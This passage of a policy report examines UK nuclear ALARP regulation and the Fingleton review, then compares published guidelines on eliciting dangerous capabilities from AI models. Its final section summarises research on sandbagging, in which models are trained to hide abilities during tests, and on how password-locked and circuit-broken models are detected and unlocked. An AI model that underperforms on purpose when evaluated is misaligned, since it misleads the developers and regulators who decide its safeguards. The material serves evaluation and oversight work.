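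Fingleton also describes a ratchet, in which the newest plant and its safety evidence can become good practice for the next one, so demands rise over time with no clear link to any increase in risk. HSE's rule that the regulator must evaluate a better precaution before enforcing it should prevent this. If Fingleton is right, people in the nuclear sector have been skipping that evaluation.

### Why firms give way

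Fingleton found that companies that think an inspector is asking for too much often add the extra control rather than argue, because they expect arguing to take more effort. Some newcomers to the UK also worry that arguing will damage their reputation with regulators.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter costs £1m and brings £50,000 of benefit. Its cost is 20 times its benefit, so the company would probably win the argument against fitting it even at a factor of 10. But if winning takes three months and each month of delay costs £1m, the company saves £2m by fitting the filter. A more lenient legal test would not change its decision, because it would probably win under the current one.

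During the assessment of the boiling water reactor, for example, its designers added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation of the radioactive waste building and the fuel handling area. Fingleton calls the change expensive and puts the reduction in emissions at one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he means the limit for the public, which is 1 millisievert (mSv) a year, the filters cut the most exposed person's dose by 0.0001 mSv a year. On the standard assumption that each millisievert adds 0.005 per cent to a person's chance of dying of cancer, this reduces that person's risk by about 1 in 200 million a year. Even if 10,000 people each avoided that dose for 60 years, the benefit would be about £4,000 using the value of a death in HSE's 2003 checklist, or £40,000 at a factor of 10. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) cautions against adding up very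 small doses like this, but the uncertainty would have to be enormous to justify an expensive filter.

Companies that do argue can win under the present law and benchmark. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, pressed for a proportionate approach to earthquake protection in a new facility and saved about £94m and nine months.

### A target far below background radiation

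Fingleton's most detailed criticism concerns ONR's numerical risk figures, not engineering practice. ONR sets two figures for each of nine types of risk. A new facility should at least meet the higher figure, the basic safety level. If the risk is below the lower figure, the basic safety objective, ONR does not consider it a good use of its resources to examine the safety case further.

The objective for public exposure comes from HSE's view that a risk of death of 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. At 5 per cent per sievert, the dose that carries this risk is

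0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv a year.

The average person in the UK receives 2.7 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv. The ICRP and the UK Health Security Agency recommend that planners keep the public's dose from any one source below 0.3 mSv, which is 15 times ONR's objective. In 2006 ONR's predecessor, the nuclear inspectorate within HSE, lowered the dose objectives because average doses in the industry had fallen, although ONR acknowledges that estimates of the risk had not changed significantly.

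The comparison with background radiation is weaker than it looks. By the same arithmetic, 2.7 mSv a year carries a risk of about 1 in 7,400, which is higher than HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. Either the arithmetic overstates the danger of small doses, as some critics believe, or people already face more risk from background radiation than HSE would let a company impose on them. In both cases, the background level doesn't show how much radiation a company may add. The 2006 change is better evidence for Fingleton, since the inspectorate tightened its targets because the industry had improved, not because the hazard had turned out to be worse.

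Defenders of the numerical objectives reply that nobody has to reach them and that inspectors use them only to decide when to stop asking questions. Fingleton answers that ONR's own principles describe the objectives as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", so companies and inspectors naturally aim for them. ONR also tells operators that meeting an objective may not be enough, because the law requires them to do better if they reasonably can.

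### Is the fault in the benchmark?

Some people who work with the system blame the way it is used. The Nuclear Institute, the industry's professional body, told the taskforce that the framework is mostly proportionate but that regulators sometimes apply it disproportionately. ONR accepts that the industry's or regulators' reading of "so far as is reasonably practicable" has in some cases "led to disproportionate outcomes". It also points to its 2024 stakeholder survey (150 responses), in which 75 per cent agreed that its enforcement was proportionate to the breach. That is reassuring about enforcement but has little bearing on Fingleton's complaint, because a designer who adds an unnecessary filter has not breached anything.

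Fingleton's evidence also has limits. He does not cite the evidence for his case studies, partly to let people speak openly, so outsiders cannot check whether the inspectors had better reasons than he reports. He does not say how much the filters or the argument over the fuel pool cost. His most startling figure is £700m for fish protection at Hinkley Point C, which would save about one salmon every 12 years, along with larger numbers of other fish. That cost arises from nature conservation law, not ALARP. Under that law, the courts require developers to remove all reasonable scientific doubt about harm to a protected site.

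The examples that do concern safety mostly show people misusing the benchmark. The lift limit came from a different kind of reactor, and the filters would probably have failed the *Edwards* test. Fingleton reports the same confusion over ordinary hazards on nuclear sites, where companies apply nuclear standards to lifting equipment and high-voltage electricity even when a failure could not affect nuclear safety.

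But the benchmark itself makes some of this likely. Good practice gives the regulator a firm minimum, but the company gets only a qualified assurance that meeting it is enough, especially at high-hazard sites. Fingleton complains that regulators are too often happy to say "not good enough" but unwilling to say what would be. A cautious company will overspend if it doesn't know how much more than the minimum the regulator might require and a wrong guess would mean a costly delay.

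To address this, he recommended that ministers direct ONR to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". At present the legal duty still applies at that level. Such a direction would give companies a point at which they could stop reducing risk, although the exception would have to cover accidents that are unlikely to kill any particular person but could kill hundreds at once.

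### Replacing "gross disproportion"

Fingleton also wanted to change the legal test. He argued that the case law is inconsistent, citing Lord Mance's remark in *Baker v Quantum* that the word "gross" has no place in it, and that other countries do not use the idea. New regulations would ask whether a measure is proportionate. They would list the matters to consider: the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the harm it could do and to how many people, and the cost, time and difficulty of the measure. Two further items on the list would change more than the wording:

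- any relevant policy guidance from the Secretary of State or the regulator;
- whether the measure might prevent "a desirable activity" from taking place.

HSE currently does not consider a project's viability when judging whether its risks are ALARP. The second item would make viability a factor, at least for projects that someone considers desirable, and the first would let ministers influence the judgement without changing the law again.

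The effect on the weighing itself depends on what happens to the proportion factor. If "proportionate" meant a factor of 1, the chemical plant from earlier sections could decline to install a £20,000 sensor that would bring a benefit of £4,642, leaving the chance of an explosion twice as high as it would be with the sensor. A large factor also protects against bad estimates, which for rare accidents can be ten times too high or too low.

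Removing the word "gross" might make no difference to Fingleton's own examples. He says that in practice the nuclear sector uses a factor of 10 for an installation at the basic safety level, falling to 1 at the objective. Many of the measures he criticises reduce risks that are already very small, where the factor is close to 1. The change would therefore mostly affect larger risks, for which he offers much less evidence of waste.

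The evidence better supports his proposal to use cost-benefit analysis more often. Nuclear companies routinely calculate how much a measure would reduce the risk, but they seldom compare the result with the cost, and most of their ALARP arguments are qualitative. A rough calculation would have shown at once that the filters weren't worth their cost. Such a calculation would be less reliable for a major reactor accident, whose frequency nobody can observe.

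In its March 2026 response, the UK government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations but was more cautious about this one. It promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation rather than abolish it, "having regard to" Fingleton's suggested changes. It also promised that no option would reduce protection for workers or the public. It can keep that promise if the new definition only stops companies from doing more than the law already requires. If the definition lowers the factor for substantial risks, as in the sensor case, some people will be less well protected.

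Fingleton proposed to define proportionality for the whole of the 1974 Act, which reaches well beyond nuclear sites. He named HSE among the bodies responsible and wanted *Reducing risks, protecting people* rewritten to match. The government, however, describes its aim as helping "employers in the nuclear industry", and has ruled out changing HSE's tolerability framework for other sectors. It plans to use section 15 of the Act, the general power to make health and safety regulations. Even a definition confined to nuclear sites could be awkward, because the same words in sections 2 and 3 would then mean one thing at a power station and possibly another at a refinery, and the refinery's lawyers would point out the difference.

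39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026) accepts that reform may be desirable but raises a different worry, that it could weaken regulatory independence and established principles of administrative law. The government also intends to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth when it carries out its functions. Combined with ministerial guidance on what is proportionate, this could make it harder for an inspector to insist on an expensive precaution at a project that ministers want finished.

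The government planned to consult industry and trade unions on the definition by summer 2026 and to finalise any changes before the end of the year. Other parts of the programme have fallen behind schedule. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some of the promised clarifications, including those on how to define risk, were more than 90 days late by the end of September. Until new regulations take effect, companies and inspectors have to use the test in the case law.

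### Rewriting the guidance

ONR can change its guidance without waiting for Parliament. In February 2026, regulators and industry published shared principles, and ONR's *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) announced a new policy team that would run workshops for inspectors and companies on misunderstandings about good practice. The principles keep good practice as the benchmark. The UK government's *Application of ALARP and BAT in nuclear industry*, which sets them out, says companies in most cases show that a risk is ALARP by applying established good practice and standards.

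ONR is also revising its Safety Assessment Principles, including some of the dose objectives. It consulted on a draft from 27 July to 18 September 2026 and expects to publish the final version in December, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026). Under the government's plan, ONR must make clear in its revised guidance that identifying relevant good practice is up to duty-holders, who may take it from other hazardous industries. Fingleton thought the nuclear sector too often ignored what oil and gas, aviation and pharmaceutical companies had learned. Letting duty-holders identify good practice need not conflict with HSE's rule that an industry cannot recognise its own practice, as long as the regulator still decides whether to accept the benchmark a company proposes.

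On 30 September 2026 ONR announced a separate policy, *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*. Its notice, which a nuclear news site reprinted below Wangmo's article, stresses that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept and that the law does not prescribe it. An inspector therefore cannot treat a departure from good practice as a breach in itself, and must ask whether the company has met its legal duty. (Approved Codes of Practice are a partial exception because of their special effect in criminal trials.)

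The policy lists places where inspectors may look for good practice, from Approved Codes and published regulatory guidance to wider industry and international sources, including some outside the nuclear sector. ONR calls them sources of "potential" good practice, so a document of a listed type does not automatically become the benchmark. The inspector has to judge whether it is relevant to the particular duty and plant. ONR says the policy will make regulation more efficient without lowering the standard of safety.

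An inspector who followed this policy could still raise Sizewell B's lift limit with the designers of a boiling water reactor, but would have to explain why a limit from one type of reactor suited another. The inspector would also have good reason to look at how boiling water reactors abroad handle their fuel, which is the evidence Hitachi-GE had originally offered.

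## What do published elicitation guidelines tell AI evaluators to do?

Before releasing an AI model, developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The results help them decide whether to release the model and what safeguards it needs, so a test that misses an ability can lead to a bad decision. Capability elicitation means bringing out what a trained model can do so that tests do not understate it. Since 2024, a research non-profit, several government institutes and a group of policy researchers have published guidelines on how to do it or report it.

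### Why a plain test can mislead

If an evaluator asks a model to find a security flaw in a server and the model fails, it may lack the skill. But it may also have lacked a command line to inspect the server or enough computing time to finish, or it may have refused because its developer trained it to turn down such requests. Only a lack of skill would limit what the model could do for a determined attacker.

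The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the usual elicitation techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Evaluators can write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, or give it tools such as a command line or internet access. They can generate several answers and keep the best. They can also build a scaffold, which is software that lets the model work in steps and refine its answer, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. According to research that AISI cites, the gains can match those from training a model with five to twenty times as much computing power.

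A model's score also depends on how much computing power it uses during the test. UK AISI describes capability as a curve that shows how the score changes as the model uses more computing power. If the score is still rising when the evaluator stops, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

A developer that relies on too low a score may release a model with weaker safeguards than it needs. The model's users can then try thousands of prompts that the evaluators never thought of. The mistake is hardest to correct when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can copy and modify them and the developer cannot take them back.

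Elicitation can also produce a score that is too high. If evaluators keep adjusting their prompts until the model passes a particular set of questions, the prompts may work only on those questions. This is called overfitting, and it is why most of the guidelines tell evaluators to set some questions aside.

### METR's working draft

METR, a non-profit research organisation, tests whether AI models can carry out dangerous work on their own. In March 2024 it published guidelines for capability elicitation, together with a collection of test tasks and an example protocol for a whole evaluation. METR called the collection a "beta", numbered it version 0.1 and warned readers to expect bugs and mistakes. It hoped to publish improved versions, but in January 2026 its research page still described the 2024 guidelines and listed no successor.

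The method starts by dividing tasks into a development set, which evaluators practise on, and a test set, which they use for the final measurement. METR suggests building the development set from its public tasks and the test set from tasks it has not published. Evaluators then work on the development set, repeatedly improving the prompts and scaffold and fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on selected examples. They will probably want a third set of tasks for this training, to avoid overfitting to the development set.

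Evaluators decide whether they have done enough by asking whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance on the test tasks. As with the ALARP test, they do not have to do everything physically possible. They have still done enough if the only remaining improvements would take a year to find or could be found only by luck.

METR is more exact about computing budgets. It says evaluators should be ready to spend at least twice what a person would be paid to do the task. For example, if an engineer paid £100 an hour would need eight hours for a task (invented figures), the model's budget should be at least £1,600. With a smaller budget, the model might fail a task that it would finish for an attacker willing to spend more.

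METR also has a rule for uncertain results. Suppose a developer has promised stronger precautions if its model reaches a certain score, and wants to be 95 per cent confident that the model falls short. If the confidence interval includes the threshold after one run of every task, the developer can either rerun all the tasks until the interval lies below the threshold or treat the model as having crossed it. A developer that chooses more runs must correct for having stopped when the result suited it, because repeated testing will eventually produce a favourable result by chance. Missing evidence therefore counts against a developer that wants to take fewer precautions, as it did against the Coal Board in *Edwards*.

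Whenever a model gets less than full marks on a run, evaluators should also read the transcript, the record of what the model did, and work out why it failed. They should make sure that the cause was not a fault in the task, the scoring, the scaffold or the computers running the test. They should also check that the model does better on easier tasks, with a success rate close to 100 per cent on the easiest, and that a handful of tasks do not dominate the score.

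The guidelines call a failure spurious if its cause is easy to fix and is not a limit of the model. They tell evaluators to correct such failures even when they appear during the final test. METR argues that this makes evaluators less likely to miss an ability that someone else could easily bring out, and that they don't have to do all the elicitation work in advance.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. In 100 test runs, its model succeeds 40 times. (These figures are invented.) If the runs are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is about 30.4 to 49.6 per cent. The whole interval is below 50 per cent, so the developer could announce that its model had stayed under the threshold.

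An evaluator then reads the 60 failed transcripts and sorts them by cause:

| Cause of failure | Runs | What the evaluator does | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring program rejected a correct answer | 6 | Corrects the score | 6 |
| The test computer crashed | 9 | Repairs it and repeats the runs | 5 |
| The scaffold lost the model's final answer | 5 | Repairs it and repeats the runs | 2 |
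| The model's own reasoning was wrong | 40 | Leaves the failures in place | 0 |

The score rises from 40 to 53 per cent, although the model has not changed, and the confidence interval now runs from about 43 to 63 per cent. Under METR's rule, the developer must either run more tests or treat the model as over the threshold.

The result depends on the evaluator's judgement. Counting all 20 spurious failures as successes would have given a score of 60, even though the model passed only seven of the 14 repeated runs. If ten of the 40 reasoning failures also began with an instruction that could be read in two ways, one evaluator might blame the model for choosing the wrong reading, while another might rewrite the instruction and repeat the runs. METR acknowledges that the method can overstate a model's abilities if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious, and understate them if evaluators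 wrongly treat spurious failures as real. The method may also miss weaknesses that further work could easily fix, if they never show up as distinct failures.

Small corrections can matter even more after METR combines the results. Its example protocol from METR sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, and each level is four times as long as the one before. Evaluators add up the average success rates on all the levels to get a total, *L*, and convert it into a time horizon in hours:

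*H* = 4^*L* ÷ 60

In one of METR's illustrations, a model succeeds on all the tasks at the lowest level, on 94, 80, 50 and 10 per cent at the next four levels, and on none at the hardest. *L* is therefore about 3.3 and the horizon about 1.7 hours. If correcting spurious failures raised the success rate by 20 percentage points at two levels, *L* would rise by 0.4 and the horizon would increase to about 3 hours.

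A developer should then add a margin for improvements that people may make after the test. The right margin depends on the decision. If a model's weights are public, for instance, the developer has to allow for outsiders fine-tuning it. METR published rough estimates of how much such work adds, but thought others could probably do significantly better than its own team had.

METR designed the whole evaluation for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month, which it considered cheap compared with training a frontier model. Reading transcripts and correcting failures still takes a lot of work, and the method leaves much to the evaluators' judgement.

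### The AI Security Institute's checklist

AISI wrote its protocol for its own researchers, who work in teams that test models for different dangers, such as helping with cyber attacks or criminal misuse. AISI found that elicitation methods in the field were often inconsistent and transferred poorly between models or tasks. Its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising elicitation and turned the result into a checklist.

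Much of the checklist concerns experimental design. Researchers establish a baseline score to compare a new technique with, decide what type of analysis they will use, and run a small pilot study. Without a baseline, a team that scored 60 per cent with an elaborate scaffold could not tell whether the scaffold had helped, because the model might have scored the same with a simple prompt.

Researchers must also guard against two standard machine learning problems. One is data leakage, where information about the test answers reaches the model or the people tuning it. The other is a difference between the practice and test tasks, which can make a technique look better or worse than it is.

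AISI's researchers report their results in a common format and include the techniques that did not work, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. Reporting the failures also lets readers see how many techniques the team tried.

The rest of the checklist covers what AISI calls craftsmanship: how to write prompts and build scaffolds, how to find and fix egregious failures, and how to make sure the model uses its tools properly. Researchers should exhaust the prompting techniques that might improve performance, including chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Because new techniques appear every month, a researcher could reasonably ask when to stop.

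AISI treats some of this advice, especially on the more intuitive and creative parts of the work, as "evolving norms", and has set up a working group to coordinate it. That seems sensible, because elicitation methods change with each generation of models. But a company following the checklist would have more settled guidance for its baseline and pilot study than for its choice of prompts.

AISI also relates elicitation effort to the people who might misuse the model. A lone amateur might be able to copy a clever prompt from the internet, while a well-funded group could run many copies of the model together and hire experts to judge the output. Evaluators can therefore use different levels of elicitation to estimate what different attackers could achieve, which is more informative than a single maximum score.

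### Instructions for outside evaluators

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the UK, the US, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Its *Best Practice* (2026), published in July, is a guide for third-party evaluators, the companies and institutes that test models they did not build. The guide covers automated tests, in which software marks the answers, and assumes that the evaluator is using a test somebody else wrote.

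Its most specific instruction on elicitation is to divide the test questions into three sets. Evaluators explore the model's behaviour by hand on two to five questions. They adjust prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the total, and use the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only after tuning is complete. The network calls tuning on the questions that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and refers readers to AISI's protocol for more detail on the split.

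Splitting the questions makes the final score less precise, because fewer questions are left to measure it. An evaluator with 200 questions might explore with 4, tune with 146 and keep 50 for the final score. If the model answers half of those 50 correctly, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 14 percentage points either side of the score, twice as far as it would with all 200. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. An evaluator with thousands of questions would not need to use three-quarters of them for tuning.

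Evaluators should also record and justify the settings that affect a model's answers, including how much it reasons before replying, how much randomness it uses, which company's computers run it and whether its safeguards are on. The number of attempts is especially easy to overlook. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has about a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, so an evaluator could truthfully report either figure. The network tells evaluators to choose the measure that suits their purpose and state which one they used.

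Evaluators must record each change to the protocol, including the settings they discarded, along with the reason for the change and its effect. They should also read transcripts for signs that the model cheated, such as by finding the answers online, or detected that it was being tested.

NAAIMES matches elicitation to the purpose of the evaluation, which is not always to find the highest possible score. An evaluator who wants to know how reliably a model will answer customers should reproduce the conditions those customers will meet. One who wants to know whether the model could help a skilled attacker needs to try much harder to draw out its capabilities. Two evaluators could therefore follow the guide correctly with the same model and get very different scores.

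The guide does not cover tests of AI agents, which use tools and work through long tasks, although many of its practices apply to those tests too. For the additional problems that agents raise, it refers readers to other sources, including METR's example protocol, a draft that was therefore still in use as a reference more than two years after publication. The network also leaves open whether a cheaper version of an evaluation that uses less computing power counts as good practice, a question that matters a good deal to small evaluators.

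The guide's other main source is NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI released it for public comment in January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, as the draft is titled, describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. CAISI wrote them mainly for technical staff at organizations that build, use or test AI systems. According to the network, the draft calls elicitation "performance optimisation". The network refers evaluators to the draft for more detail on prompts, settings and scoring.

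CAISI asked commenters which of the practices were already established and which were only emerging. The consultation closed at the end of March, but the network's guide still linked to the initial draft in July. The two texts are also not independent evidence of agreement, because CAISI hosted the network's meeting on automated evaluations in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) reported that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of CAISI's own efforts.

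METR had already suggested expanded guidance on elicitation in September 2024, in its response to the American institute's earlier draft on managing the misuse of powerful models.

### What developers should disclose

Most developers publish each major model with a report that summarises its safety tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what these reports should contain, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, and three of its 28 criteria concern elicitation. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point if it meets only the minimum.

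The developer must identify the version of the model it tested. If it released a different version, full credit requires an estimate of how far the two versions' abilities differ. A version with safeguards can score higher than one without them. McCaslin and colleagues found an OpenAI report in which this happened on two tests. Fine-tuning a model to stop it refusing can apparently damage its other abilities.

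The developer must also state which safeguards were active during each test and whether the evaluators tried to get round them. For full credit, it must describe how much effort they made, for example in hours of work, or explain why they did not need to try. If refusals affected the result, the developer should disclose by how much.

Finally, the developer lists its elicitation methods: how it prompted the model, how it selected answers, what tools and scaffold it supplied and whether it fine-tuned the model. Full credit requires much more detail, including how the developer designed the prompts, what data it used for fine-tuning and the maximum time or computing budget. Readers would learn very little from a statement that "custom fine-tuning" took place. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and publish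 that body's statement instead.

McCaslin and colleagues emphasise that they are grading how a test is reported, not the test itself. A developer that spent only one afternoon on elicitation could earn full marks by describing that work thoroughly. They refer readers to AISI's guidance for advice on doing elicitation well. They draw on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, for other matters, including a classification of biological tests and the risks of publishing sensitive details.

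*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes that evaluators file a time-stamped plan before they collect any data, and later explain each departure from it. This would help guard against developers spending too little time on elicitation, because one that had planned six weeks and stopped after one would have to give a reason.

### Who could check?

The texts differ in how much they leave to the evaluator's judgement, and in what an outsider would need to see.

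| Text | Written by | Mainly for | Instructions on elicitation | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Research non-profit | Developers and evaluators testing autonomous abilities | Detailed on budgets, repeated runs and failed runs; broad on when to stop | Transcripts and, ideally, access to the model |
| UK AISI | Government institute | Its own researchers | Firm on experimental design; evolving on prompts and scaffolds | Internal experiment records |
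| NAAIMES | Ten-member international network | Third-party evaluators | Suggested sizes for the question sets; otherwise mostly what to consider and record | Logs, settings and the division of questions |
| NIST | US government body | Technical staff at developers, users and evaluators | Preliminary, voluntary practices for automated tests | Evaluation records |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Researchers at non-profits, a university and METR | Developers and readers of their reports | Detailed on disclosure only | The published report, plus a third party's statement on sensitive details |

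Disclosure is the easiest part to check, because anyone can score a published model report against STREAM. Five people tested a nearly final version of STREAM on two model reports, and its designers clarified the wording in response so that independent graders would reach similar scores.

Checking how an evaluator ran a test takes more access. A reviewer could tell from logs that the evaluator had set aside 50 questions and run them only at the end, but not whether somebody had read those questions while writing the prompts. Transcripts are better evidence on failed runs. In the worked example, a reviewer with all 60 transcripts could see whether the computer really crashed nine times, and could argue with the evaluator about the ambiguous instruction.

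Whether the evaluators tried hard enough is the most difficult thing to verify, because even a complete and honest record contains only the methods they thought of. METR's question about another team at least suggests a direct test, in which a second team gets the same model and sees how far it can raise the score in a few weeks. That team would need access to the model, often with its safeguards removed, and enough computing power for a serious attempt.

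---

*Note to the editor, not part of the section: I did not use the page with METR's elicitation guidelines (S3). The researcher marked it "editor to confirm use" because the tool had barred what appears to be the same text and said not to seek it elsewhere, and I saw no confirmation. The account of METR therefore rests on its companion protocol and overview pages. It leaves out the "real" and "tradeoff" failure classes, the detailed stopping rule, the full list of red flags, the third-party review procedure and the final attestation. These can be added if you confirm the page.*

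## Would these guidelines meet HSE's conditions?

HSE defines good practice as standards "for controlling risk", but elicitation guidelines are for measuring what a model can do. Following them makes test scores more accurate without making the model any less dangerous. They may therefore be the wrong kind of document for HSE to recognise, however good they are.

### Measuring a hazard

In HSE's terms, a model's ability to break into computer networks is a hazard. The risk also depends on who can use the model, what they want to do with it and how well its safeguards work. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* likewise notes that factors outside the system influence the risk, and that evaluators therefore also have to work out how an ability could lead to harm.

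HSE prefers removing a hazard to managing it with procedures and protective equipment. This preference doesn't apply to elicitation guidelines, because testing a model's capabilities does neither.

A method of measurement may require little of anyone. BS 5330, the noise standard in *Baker v Quantum*, gave employers a method for estimating hearing loss but did not specify when to act, and an average employer could ignore it without being negligent.

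However, British law requires firms to assess their risks as well as control them. Regulation 3 of the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 requires every employer to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to its workers and to other people its business affects. This duty is not limited to what is reasonably practicable, but HSE defines good practice by whether it satisfies "the law", which includes laws that set absolute standards. A regulator can therefore recognise an adequate method of assessing risks as good practice.

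HSE has similar precedents. The fuel-storage guidance after Buncefield included an assessment method, layer of protection analysis, and HSE's assessors fail a safety report that leaves out a possible major accident. A developer that overlooked its model's ability to write malware would be making a similar mistake.

The second argument is stronger, provided that the regulator says exactly what it is recognising. Elicitation guidelines could be a benchmark for whether a developer has assessed its model adequately, but meeting them could not show that the developer has reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

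Suppose two developers follow the same guidelines and their models both complete 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. One developer lets only vetted security companies use its model and monitors what they do, while the other publishes its model's weights. Their assessments are equally good, but the risks are very different. Evaluators also often disable or bypass a model's safeguards during elicitation, so the score doesn't measure how well those safeguards would work. The AI Security Institute tests safeguards separately.

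A developer may use a low score to justify having fewer safeguards. The quality of the guidelines matters most in that case.

### Cost and benefit

HSE expects anyone writing good practice to have weighed the cost of precautions against their benefits. METR comes closest to doing this, describing its 2024 guidelines as a reasonable attempt to balance safety and cost. But the month's work it expects of a small team reflects how much developers can manage, and METR does not estimate how much harm that work would prevent.

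The AI Security Institute adjusts its testing effort to the level of concern. Its lightest tests are automated and take a few days. If they produce a worrying or surprising result, the institute moves on to one or two weeks of tests with elicitation designed for the particular model, and then, if necessary, to several weeks of work by experts. This is sensible, but it relies on the lightest tests to show when more testing is needed. The institute says it is an open question how often they would miss something that the longer tests would find.

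Better evidence on cost now exists for one part of elicitation, the amount of text a model may read and write during a test. Evaluators count this in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, with far larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. The models could also submit as many as 999 answers in each run. On the five sets where the researchers compared the usual budget with the larger one, the average gains were:

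| Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

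Suppose a million tokens cost £1 and an evaluator runs 100 tasks five times each. If every run used its full allowance, the larger budget would add £7,000 to the cost of SWE-Bench Pro and about £2,500 to the cost of Humanity's Last Exam. Each extra percentage point would cost more than 100 times as much on SWE-Bench Pro as on Humanity's Last Exam.

But a higher score is a benefit only if it could change the developer's decision about safeguards. Twelve extra points would do so if the model had been five points below the level at which the developer promised stronger safeguards, but not if it were still 40 points below. To weigh costs and benefits as HSE asks, a guideline's writers would have to consider how likely a better test is to change the decision and how bad the wrong decision would be. The guidelines don't cover this, so they meet HSE's condition on cost but not on benefit.

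### Feasibility

Evaluators can do this work, since METR, the AI Security Institute and the larger developers already do it. But outside evaluators depend on the developer for access. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. An evaluator with only the public product could not follow the parts of METR's guidelines that involve training the model.

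Time is the other constraint, and the AI Security Institute calls rigorous testing on a tight timetable a key challenge, especially before a release. The guidelines are feasible for developers and for evaluators that developers choose to help. A regulator would have to secure the same access for anyone else.

### Can elicitation recover a hidden ability?

It is harder to show that elicitation works, because nobody knows the full abilities of a real model. Researchers get round this by hiding an ability they know a model has and then trying to recover it.

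In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to restore the hidden performance without the password, on tasks such as coding, mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

Fine-tuning on correct answers worked well. On tasks that needed a long answer, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, although the multiple-choice test took a few hundred. Results were worse when the examples came from a weaker model. Without good examples, the researchers could still recover much of the ability by letting the model attempt tasks and rewarding correct answers. This failed when too few attempts were correct, as on mathematics, where the weaker model rarely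 found a good solution.

Greenblatt and colleagues warned that a password is a simple switch, and that real models may hide abilities in more complicated ways. Their method is also less reliable for abilities that no human can demonstrate, because nobody can write the correct answers to train the model on.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the test more realistic by setting two teams against each other. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid their full ability when tested on some tasks. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the second team. That team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how any of the five had been trained.

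After 160 hours of work on transcripts, prompts and the models' internal activity, the investigators had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

Elicitation worked much better than detection. Training on a single correct answer to a test question fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, which is why the investigators struggled to tell harmless models from sandbagging ones. This matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, because the improved score is the one to report either way.

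The example had to come from a task on which the models were sandbagging. Training on other tasks did not remove the sandbagging, and neither did training the models not to refuse. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train on examples from the test itself, but they note that both sandbagging models came from the same original model and that password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock.

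Later work suggests that no single technique is reliable. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several techniques on models from *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025). Some of these models had a password lock, and others were "circuit-broken", meaning that training had disrupted their internal processing to suppress the ability. The "instruct" versions had also been trained to follow instructions.

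| Model | Supplying the start of the answer | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | Fine-tuning the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.0 | 57.8 | 39.2 | 28.2 |
| Password-locked, instruct | 50.3 | 51.4 | 21.5 | 17.8 |
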